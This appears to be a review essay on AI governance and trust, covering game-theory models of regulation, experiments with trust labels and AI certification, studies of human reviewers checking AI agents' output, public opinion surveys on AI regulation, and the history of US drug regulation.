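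In the model, an enforcing regulator catches every violation. If it caught only a share q of them, a developer would comply only when q·u·x·z exceeded c_P. With u = 2 and c_P = 1, a regulator that missed more than half of all violations could not secure compliance even if everybody trusted and every regulator enforced. A higher penalty would make up for poor detection only to a point, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. The model's regulator also punishes a developer only after a user has been harmed, whereas a medicines regulator, for instance, can keep an unsafe product from being sold. Finally, the model treats every developer that complies as safe, so it cannot represent rules that are out of date or aimed at the wrong danger, which are the main worry with a fast-moving technology.

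Some omissions probably make the results too optimistic. The models assume that AI harms only the people who choose to adopt it. If a system is useful to its users but dangerous to bystanders, as a tool for writing fraudulent emails is, discerning users will not restrain its developer. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge leaving out most of the competition between developers and the possibility that a company moves to a country with lighter rules. *Trust or Check?* also leaves out developers who behave well at first and cut corners once users relax, although a user who relaxes after three good rounds encourages this strategy.

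Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Neither model accounts for developers' conscience or professional pride, and real regulators often care about their work for reasons besides money. Regulators always shirk in the basic model because they are paid the same either way, so the result is not a prediction about civil servants.

Neither paper takes its quantities from a real market or regulator. The models can show that a set of incentives is enough to produce an outcome, or that a popular remedy, such as a bigger fine, fails under stated conditions. They cannot show whether any actual regulator's costs exceed its funding, or how many users check a regulator's record before opening an app. Alalawi and colleagues call for real-world tests of their predictions.

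*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) uses a different kind of model and finds that the level of trust is a poor guide to its stability. In this model, trust in public bodies that use AI spreads through a social network while controversies flare up and fade. People are influenced by their contacts, drift back towards their original opinion and react to scandals, and each scandal makes further ones more likely. Lai and colleagues derive an exact condition for recovery, which is that the effects of a shock must shrink at each step once all the feedbacks have run. Whether this condition is met depends on how strong the feedbacks are and how long people remember, and hardly at all on the initial level of trust. Trust can therefore be high but one scandal away from collapse, or low but stable. The model tracks only perceptions, so a system that treats people unfairly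 can meet the condition as easily as a fair one.

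## Experiments on labels, certificates and human reviewers

Game-theory models of regulation rely on guesses about users, such as that they look up a regulator's record before adopting a product, or that they check the product themselves until checking is no longer worth it. Experimenters can test these guesses by showing a certificate to only some people, or by giving people advice from a machine that is sometimes wrong. Most label experiments have measured only whether labels increase trust, not whether they make trust better match how trustworthy the product is.

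### Labels that raise trust and labels that do not

Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the Swiss census. Labels raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, particularly when the stakes were high. By contrast, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally did not change trust in the AI system. Trust rose only among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

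*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed figures from three experiments. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob decides who gets an interview. Some saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation, and others saw no label. In the third experiment, half the participants instead judged a system that recommends music. The table shows how much higher the ratings were with a label, on a seven-point scale.

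| Participants | Label | Trust in the system's competence | Trust in its goodwill and integrity | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128, mostly in Germany | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 232, mostly in Germany | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| The same 232 | Lists the EU expert group's seven requirements | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 846, almost all in the UK | Lists the seven requirements | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

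The simple label's effect on trust in MyJob's competence was twice as large in the second experiment as in the first, although the label and the system were the same. Both experiments recruited volunteers through social media. The third used a panel that resembled the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, so its smaller effects are the best guide. The effect on trust in competence was still sizeable, at around two-thirds of a standard deviation.

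Participants in the third experiment also rated another system without a label. Those who had just seen a labelled system rated the unlabelled one's competence at 3.92 on average, compared with 4.21 among those who had not, and were less willing to use it. An uncertified developer therefore loses some trust when a rival gets a certificate. This is fair if the developer failed the audit, but not if it never applied or is still waiting. The effect could be weaker outside the laboratory, because the experimenters told participants that the system had no certificate, and few companies would announce that about their own systems.

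Label studies may disagree for several reasons. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wischnewski's group explained its result with a "trust tipping point", the theory that labels help most when people find a system moderately trustworthy and do little at either extreme. The UK experiment is compatible with this theory but doesn't test it well, because people rated the unlabelled systems near the middle of the scale. Familiarity could matter too. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) mentions a 2008 study in which labels had no effect, possibly because participants did not know what they meant. The most likely explanation seems to be the issuer. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria from the European Commission's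 expert group. Participants who believed this had reason to trust the issuer, and in the study by Wischnewski and colleagues, seals worked for the people who trusted the issuer.

These experiments cannot show whether the extra trust was warranted, because MyJob does not exist and no panel examined it. The added effect of listing the seven requirements is therefore a little worrying, since a dishonest company can print the list as easily as an honest one.

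A better test would vary both the certificate and the quality of the system. The AI vendor OwnYourAI summarises research of this kind. Certification gave users high expectations, so a certified system that turned out to be unreliable lost more trust than an unreliable system without a certificate. Experience can therefore correct the trust created by a misleading certificate, if users notice the failures.

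### Choosing among good and bad AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on AI systems that actually differed in quality. The 330 participants, recruited online, each made 30 decisions about whether a photographed skin lesion was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer each question themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned £0.10 for every correct answer.

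Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy score from outside tests. A third of the bad systems still had high scores, because poor training data made them fail on cases unlike those in the tests. A system that assesses moles, for example, could do well on textbook photographs and badly on a clinic's patients.

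The chances in the table follow from these numbers. Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. The last column converts the measured rise in earnings into correct answers.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a random system with a high score is right | Extra correct answers per ten decisions when scores were visible |
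|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

To maximize earnings, a participant should use the AI when three systems are bad, use it only with the scores when six are bad, and never use it when nine are bad. Participants did use the AI less when more systems were bad, but they didn't cut back enough. They handed over about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. Showing the scores didn't significantly change how often they used the AI, but it cut the odds of picking a bad system by about 90% in the group with three bad systems, 60% with six and 55% with nine.

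Another 30 people faced nine bad systems but saw data quality as well as accuracy, so they could identify the good one with certainty. They got about three more answers right in every ten than people who saw only names. But they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, which cost them nearly a fifth of their potential earnings. Erlei and colleagues suggest the reason may be overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust of AI, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

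This experiment is good evidence that users find it hard to judge AI unaided. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right, but they still overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. However, the set of systems changed each round, so participants couldn't stay with one that had worked, as real customers can. The bad systems also did worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, and subtler faults would be harder to notice. The experiment tests only the buyers' side of Akerlof's argument about markets for lemons. Prices were fixed and the sellers were simulated, so good products could not leave the market and no seller could lie about a score.

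### Reactions to news about AI

Some of the reluctance to use good systems may come from a dislike of AI in general. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) surveyed 1,491 adults from a nationally representative US panel in March and April 2024. Everyone read three short texts, on language, medicine and dating. A randomly chosen half read about AI: the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images, and chatbot companions. The other half read about research without AI, such as how babies learn language through rhythm. After each text, participants used a five-point scale to rate whether they trusted the advance, based on the information given.

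They trusted the AI advances less in all three fields. The gap was 0.75 of a standard deviation for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating. In medicine, the gap came almost entirely from women, since men trusted the cancer algorithm about as much as the non-AI treatment. For language, fear accounted for the largest part of the explained gap. For medicine it was lower excitement, and for dating it was doubts about the benefit to society.

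These figures cannot show that learning about AI lowers trust in it, because every participant read a text and none rated the advances beforehand. The paired texts also differed in more than AI. The dating text without AI described a finding about the brain chemistry of romantic love, not a product, so a reader could accept it and still reject a chatbot partner. The small gap in medicine is more informative, because both texts there described a tool against cancer. It suggests that people judge AI largely by what it is for. But the participants had little information to judge whether either tool deserved their trust.

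### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Many policies deal with unreliable AI by requiring a person to check its output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people are mostly unable to do this, so the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms.

Human review has since become the main safeguard for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agents in use, 74% of which relied primarily on people to evaluate the results.

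Recent evidence on agents supports Green. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent whose code sometimes contained silent defects, which are faults that cause no error message. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Suppose an agent writes a payroll program that miscalculates pay in leap years. A supervisor who runs it on last month's wages will see correct figures and approve it. The number of defects participants found varied a lot from task to task, but their confidence hardly varied. Employers and regulators therefore can't judge whether review works from the number of checks reviewers run or how sure they feel. They have to plant known errors and see how many the reviewers catch.

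*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an incorrect answer from an AI. So a doctor who reviews the mole system's results may be less accurate on the cases it gets wrong than she would have been alone.

Carelessness does not seem to explain why people trust AI too much. Lab Manager's *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI* describes a simulation in which participants made decisions about drone strikes with advice from an AI. Beforehand, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a strike. Interviews and questionnaires indicated that participants took the decisions seriously, but they still trusted the AI too much.

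Experts do better in some settings. Erlei and colleagues describe one study in which endoscopists combined AI advice sensibly with their own judgement, and another in which radiologists made better decisions with AI help when the AI was certain. The radiologists failed to adjust when the AI was uncertain, although a second opinion is most useful in those cases.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) holds that whether a reviewer catches an error depends on how detectable the error is, how capable the reviewer is and whether the available interventions work. Even a capable reviewer can do little about an error that leaves no trace. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and showing them its confidence and limits when they make a decision. Reviewers also need to know that they may override the system, and that doing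 so won't hurt their careers even when their employer measures them on speed. These recommendations fit the experiments, but they are design principles, not measured improvements. Hiring sceptics is unlikely to be enough, since *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a person's general propensity to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI.

Review also takes a lot of work, and a system's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the example of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks. One possible reason is that some systems' outputs give a clearer indication of which answers need checking.

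### The case for independent certification

If users can't judge AI systems and reviewers miss their errors, specialists could examine the systems and publish a simple result. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a Digital Trust Council paper, argues for this approach. It starts from Akerlof's problem, since companies that spend heavily on safety cannot prove it to customers. Voluntary disclosure does not solve this, because a company that documents its product's weaknesses helps its competitors and anyone who wants to sue it, and it can avoid doing so by saying little.

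In a comparison of ten existing instruments, including NIST's framework and the EU AI Act, only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, got the top rating as a signal that buyers can use. None of the ten required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

One proposal is for a body with no ties to the AI industry to issue certificates in tiers, with higher tiers requiring stronger evidence of benefit. The body would examine products in use as well as models before release. The LEED rating for green buildings works similarly, with four levels and partial credit. The proposed route to adoption follows the example of SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how companies protect customer data, which spread because corporate buyers began to insist on it.

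Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer two objections to certification. The first is that nobody can yet measure enough. They reply that leading developers already keep test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which a certifier could standardise and verify for the lowest tier. The second is that the law should do this job. They reply that law has more authority and force but moves too slowly, and that certification can operate in the meantime. The reply about measurement is weaker, because a lowest tier built on developers' own records would mostly cover what developers had chosen to record, and because they themselves say that no mature, widely adopted way of measuring benefit exists.

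The experiments support part of the proposal. Accurate scores steered people towards better systems, and labels made people more willing to use a product, which is the commercial reward the plan needs. But de Almeida and colleagues found this effect with a label that had no audit behind it. A sham certificate would probably sell products too, at least until users noticed failures, so a voluntary scheme would need courts or regulators to stop companies from using one.

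A certificate is also of little use when bad systems are common and the audit passes many of them. In the market with nine bad systems out of ten, three of the bad systems and the one good system had high scores, so three-quarters of the systems that looked good were bad. For most certified systems in such a market to be good, the certifier would have to pass fewer than one in nine of the bad ones.

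A new certifier would also start without a reputation, and Wischnewski and colleagues' results suggest that its seal would have little effect until people trusted the certifier. Their participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the AI system, but they understood these seals least. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, most of whom worked with AI, and found that the credibility of the labelling authority was one of the strongest influences on trust. But the interviewees disagreed about whether developers or a third party should do the certifying. Selling to corporate buyers first, as happened with SOC 2, might avoid some of these problems, since a purchasing department can read the full audit report. The label experiments tested members of the public, so they are little help in predicting what corporate buyers would do.

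### Short tasks, stated trust and no enforcement

Nikolova and Angrisani's survey took about four minutes, and the experiment by Erlei and colleagues took 25. People use real products for months or years, and their first reaction to a certificate may not last once they have seen how well the product works.

Most of the label studies also rely on self-reported trust. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, object that researchers often use general trust ratings without comparing them with the AI's performance. Their study gives 418 people in the UK 15 skin-lesion cases with an AI's help and pays them for performance. It separates what participants hear about the system's limits from what they experience using it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) notes that people who say they trust an AI may still rely on themselves in the final decision. *Formal verification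 for robo-advisors* considers the reverse, whether a mathematical proof that an investment program works correctly could change how people invest without changing the trust they report.

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), controlled studies of human review mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. Reviewers could do worse at work than in these studies. Someone in an experiment on catching errors may well expect errors, while a doctor who has seen the mole system give hundreds of correct results in a row has less reason to look for one. Reviewers could also do better at work, because the doctor knows the field, can ask a colleague and will have to answer for a missed melanoma.

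The largest omission in these experiments is enforcement. In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, developers comply only because they expect a penalty, but the labels for MyJob cost nothing to obtain and nobody could take them away. All the participants acted as users, buyers or reviewers, so the results cannot show whether the threat of losing a certificate would make a developer more careful.

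## Surveys of what the public trusts and wants

Surveys are better evidence than label experiments of how much people trust real AI systems and whether they want someone to check them, though not of whether that trust is well placed. Surveys cover AI that people already use and governments they already have, whereas label experiments show people an invented product for a few minutes.

### Trust in AI and in the governments that regulate it

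The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey et al., 2025). They found that 66% regularly used AI on purpose, for work, study or personal reasons, but only 46% were willing to trust it, for example by relying on its output or giving it the information it needs to work. In all 47 countries, people had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security and effects on society.

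In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI and 80% used it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. Part of this gap may come from sampling. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of data on AI, notes that online surveys in emerging economies overrepresent young, urban and educated people. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences remained after adjusting for age and education. But data on whole populations show the opposite pattern for AI adoption, which rises with national income per person.

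Trust in regulators varies even more between countries. In March and April 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. According to Stanford HAI, 54% did on average. The United States came last at 31%, just below Japan at 32%, while Singapore came first at 81%. When the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked Americans the same year whether they trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively", 44% did, a higher share than in the Ipsos survey, and 47% did not. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

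### American opinion in autumn 2026

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought development was too fast and 8% thought it too slow. Those who said too fast included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents rated each aim separately, so they did not have to choose between them.

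Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Distrust is not evidence of bad conduct, but these results suggest that few Americans would be content with self-regulation.

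In October, the progressive polling project Navigator asked Americans to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the answers were:

- independent experts outside government and the AI industry, 48%;
- a new federal agency for AI, similar to the one that regulates food and medicines, 33%;
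- AI companies, 21%;
- an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, 21%;
- none of those listed, 17%.

Independent experts won easily, but more than half of respondents left them out even though they had three choices.

Two-thirds of Navigator's respondents wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Inexperience with AI does not explain this preference. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports on a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans, conducted in October, in which 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 73% of those who used AI every day.

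People can want AI regulated and still consider other issues more important. When Navigator Research asked which five issues the president and Congress should focus on, 21% of respondents included AI, three times the share in December 2025, while 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

### An experiment that made people choose

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method that forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary poll lets them ask for safety, innovation and jobs all at once. In December 2025 they recruited 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Participants first read short, balanced accounts of the good and harm AI could do in the workplace, in policing and in war. They then saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating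 AI, three pairs for each field. They picked one proposal from each pair and also rated both.

A computer built each proposal by choosing at random between two options on three features:

| Feature | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
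| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

The survey combined the options at random, so safety proposals appeared equally often with government and firms, and with national and international rules. Any preference for safety proposals over innovation proposals must therefore have come from the safety aim itself. Across all countries, people picked about 56% of the safety proposals they saw and 44% of the innovation proposals, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about three points each.

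These figures understate how people chose when they had a real choice. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, and those pairs always split evenly between picked and unpicked. If p is the share who picked safety when the aims differed, then

0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × p = 0.56,

which makes p about 0.6. So given one proposal for safety and one for innovation, around six in ten people chose safety. The same calculation gives about 53% for government over firms and 53% for international over national rules, which are slim majorities.

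Six in ten is also much less than the 86% in Quinnipiac's poll, partly because the experiment offered two kinds of regulation rather than a choice between regulation and none, and partly because some people chose based on the other two features. Carelessness also contributed: 39% of participants failed a demanding attention test, and preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

The countries differed more on who should regulate than on why:

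| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International | 5.28 |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National | 5.59 |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International | 5.30 |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International | 4.77 |
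| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International | 5.07 |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International | 5.54 |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference | 5.40 |

Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, but their lean towards safety was small enough to be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about economic growth, that Brazilians and South Africans may doubt their governments' ability to regulate complex technology, and that the two leading AI powers have less to gain from international rules. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

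People also had no clear preference between government and firms for AI in the workplace, but they favoured government for policing and war, and they were keenest on international rules for war. People with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job had a preference for safety about nine points smaller than people with none of these, and a preference for government about nine points larger. If policymakers mostly belong to the first group, they could easily underestimate how much other citizens want safety.

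Lundgren and Tallberg describe US policy as favouring innovation, self-regulation and national rules, and conclude that it resembles the least popular of the eight possible combinations, including among Americans. But their options leave out some of what people may want. Respondents could not choose the independent experts who did best in Navigator's poll, and no proposal stated how much innovation would be given up for safety.

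### Why people use AI they do not trust

AI use has grown while trust has stayed low, although governments often say that people will adopt AI only if they trust it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults in March. It found that 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 21% thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, about the same as the year before. Trust in the companies that deploy AI is low too. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans had a lot or some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

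The Melbourne and KPMG figures put a lower limit on this gap worldwide. If 66% of people use AI regularly and only 46% are willing to trust it, then at least 20% of people, or three in ten users, use it without being willing to trust it. The true number is higher if some people who trust AI don't use it.

This is partly because people can use something without trusting it much. In Quinnipiac's March poll, the most common answer, given by 49%, was that AI's information could be trusted "only some of the time". That answer is sensible for someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and checks anything important elsewhere, and it may even reflect calibrated trust. It would be more worrying if people who gave that answer then followed the chatbot's advice without checking, as many participants did in experiments on reviewing AI.

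Figures from Germany suggest that people use AI for convenience. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, surveyed 1,003 people aged 16 or over by telephone for *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026). Of those who used AI, 58% did so to save time, and 76% said it made their lives easier. Yet 32% of users would rather live in a world without AI. Someone who wishes nobody had AI may well still use it to write a job application if she expects other applicants to do the same.

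Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, draw on earlier research that distinguishes whether people would use AI themselves from whether they would let it make decisions and whether they think society should adopt it. Their own data, from 40,960 people in 24 countries, cover opinions on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of a favourable answer, ahead of any kind of trust in institutions. They also point out that some people may welcome AI because they trust the institutions that govern it, while others may welcome it because they distrust those institutions and hope a machine will be fairer.

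Distrust keeps some people from using AI. In Bitkom's survey, 44% of Germans who did not use AI gave a lack of trust as a reason, although more (54%) said they used other means, such as a web search. Non-users made up about 39% of the sample, so roughly one German in six avoids AI at least partly out of distrust. Low trust also limits how much authority people will give AI. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 80% of Americans said they would not take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor.

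Growth in AI use is also less steady than it looks. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 US adults each, most of whom took part in both. The share who said they had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% in February and March to 21% in June and July, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. In Germany, Bitkom's figure for use rose from 40% in 2024 to 68% in 2025, then dropped to 58% in 2026, but Bitkom changed its question during that period.

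So trust does not seem to be necessary for everyday use, though it may be for letting AI make important decisions. This weakens the argument that governments should regulate AI to encourage its use, but strengthens the argument that they should regulate it to protect people, because distrust does not stop people from using AI where mistakes could hurt them. One in five Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll had used it for medical advice, and 34% of German users had asked it about their health.

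### Whether people know the rules and trust the regulators

The polling firm Forsa asked 1,001 Germans whether they had ever heard of the EU's AI Act, and 72% had not. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* gives no date for the survey, but it quotes a remark about the "current government crisis" that suggests late 2024, so awareness may have grown since. Forsa also asked how much people trusted government policy in Germany and Europe to limit AI's possible harms through law, and 45% had little trust while 23% had none. Most respondents could not have based that judgement on the AI Act, the main law, because they had never heard of it. The survey was commissioned by the TÜV Association, which used it to call for quick implementation of the Act and represents technical inspection and certification organisations that could expect work from it.

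Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people thought AI needed regulation and only 43% thought existing laws were sufficient. Many respondents probably did not know what those laws were, so the second figure is hard to read as a verdict on them. People who learned the details might not like them either. In *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026), 1,421 laypeople assessed 48 AI systems. They wanted regulation for all 48 and a ban on none, whereas the Act prohibits some systems and leaves those with minimal risk to voluntary standards.

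Low awareness is also a problem for the model by Alalawi and colleagues, in which users' trust is conditional on a regulator's record, because people who have never heard of the law will not look up that record. The law can still help people who don't know about it, just as shoppers benefit from food safety rules they could not name. But inspectors, courts and journalists would have to put the pressure on regulators that comes from users in the model.

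Americans want more AI regulation from their government, though few of them trust it to regulate. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, people who trusted their government were no more likely than others to think that AI needs regulation, but they had a stronger preference for government over technology firms as the regulator. Many people may distrust companies more than government. In the University of Southern California survey, 71% said they did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centres, while 59% distrusted the national government on the same issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of respondents trusted neither political party to handle AI well.

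Sztompka's paradox of democracy explains why this position is coherent, since someone who distrusts both companies and officials has good reason to want both watched. But a certificate does little to reassure people who distrust its issuer, which would be a problem for one issued by the US government. "Independent experts" poll better, perhaps because the phrase leaves open who would appoint and pay them. A real body would have to settle both questions, and might lose some support as a result.

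### How the question shapes the answer

In three polls, support for halting the development of powerful AI was lower when respondents could choose a milder option. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems; 66% picked standards and 21% picked the ban. The three results are compatible if many people would accept a pause but prefer something milder when a pollster offers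 it, and quoting only the first would exaggerate the demand for a halt.

How a question describes each side matters as much as how many options it offers. Regulation that protects people from harm is more popular than regulation that protects industries from competition. In a Gallup survey, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly. Ipsos and Google asked people in 21 countries to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation and protecting affected industries through regulation. Stanford HAI reports that 58% chose innovation and 41% chose regulation.

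Offering a middle answer has a smaller effect on support for regulation. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center offered "about the right amount" as an answer, 22% chose it, but 68% still said "too little". The pattern is similar for the pace of development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought the pace too quick, 19% thought it about right and 16% were not sure. In AP-NORC's poll seven months later, almost everyone gave an opinion, with 27% saying the pace was about right and 64% saying it was too fast.

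Public opinion is unsettled on some questions. In a 2025 survey across all 50 US states, 41% of respondents said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and about a third were unsure, according to Stanford HAI. Respondents had to predict what Congress will do, which is harder than saying whether they would like more rules.

Survey results also depend on how pollsters find respondents. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys that recruited people at random and leaves out panels that anyone can join, because these can give badly wrong results. In one such panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% with a random sample. All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI, though the margin varied. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned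 than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. Lundgren and Tallberg used online panels that were not random samples. This weakens their national averages more than their comparison of safety with innovation, which relies on random variation within the sample.

Together, the American surveys leave little doubt that most Americans want more oversight of AI than they think they have. The exact size of that majority is much less certain, because rewording a question can change it by 20 points or more.

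### Why popular oversight can still fail

The March Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans to imagine an AI tool proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Even then, 81% wanted to rely on both the AI and a human, 14% on a human alone and 3% on the AI alone. Using both makes sense if the doctor would catch the tool's remaining errors. But if doctors overruled the tool when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong, diagnoses would be less accurate than with the tool alone. Only a test of doctors working with the tool could show which would happen.

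The 86% who back independent safety standards likewise answered without being told what the standards would contain, who would enforce them or how long they would delay a product. Even a standard that tested for the wrong danger would fit the question. "Slows down" could mean a month or five years, and people who would gladly wait a month for a safer chatbot might object to a five-year delay to a cancer drug.

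Public support can help oversight work. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that companies and citizens are more likely to comply with rules that match what the public wants, and that such rules last longer. If they are right, public support would make a regulator's job easier, but the regulator would still need inspectors who can recognise an unsafe system.

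## What oversight did for aircraft, medicines and nuclear power

The history of medicine, aviation and nuclear power is the closest we have to a test of whether oversight makes products safer and trust better placed, but the effect of regulation is hard to isolate. Engineers kept improving the products, and customers and courts punished the worst failures, so an industry that became safer under regulation might have done so without it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, repeats a warning from earlier work that history offers no direct counterfactuals. The most useful evidence comes from countries that handled the same product differently, and from failures that investigators later examined in detail.

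### Medicines

The United States built up its control of medicines over half a century. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) traces it from a 1906 law, which let the federal government inspect drugs already on sale and remove bad ones, to review before sale in the 1930s and the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Since then, manufacturers have had to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe.

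Congress passed the 1962 law because of thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea. It caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, a figure that *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) cites in arguing for AI regulation. Hardly any were American, because the FDA was still reviewing the drug when the harm became known. The threat of lawsuits had not kept thalidomide off the market in Europe, so it was probably the review that protected American babies.

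The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, objects that the FDA never rejected thalidomide and might well have eventually approved it. It quotes two drug researchers who believed that even the 1962 rules would not have stopped the drug. They may be right, but the review still delayed the American launch long enough for reports of harm to arrive from abroad. When a developer releases an AI model in most countries on the same day, those countries get no such warning from one another.

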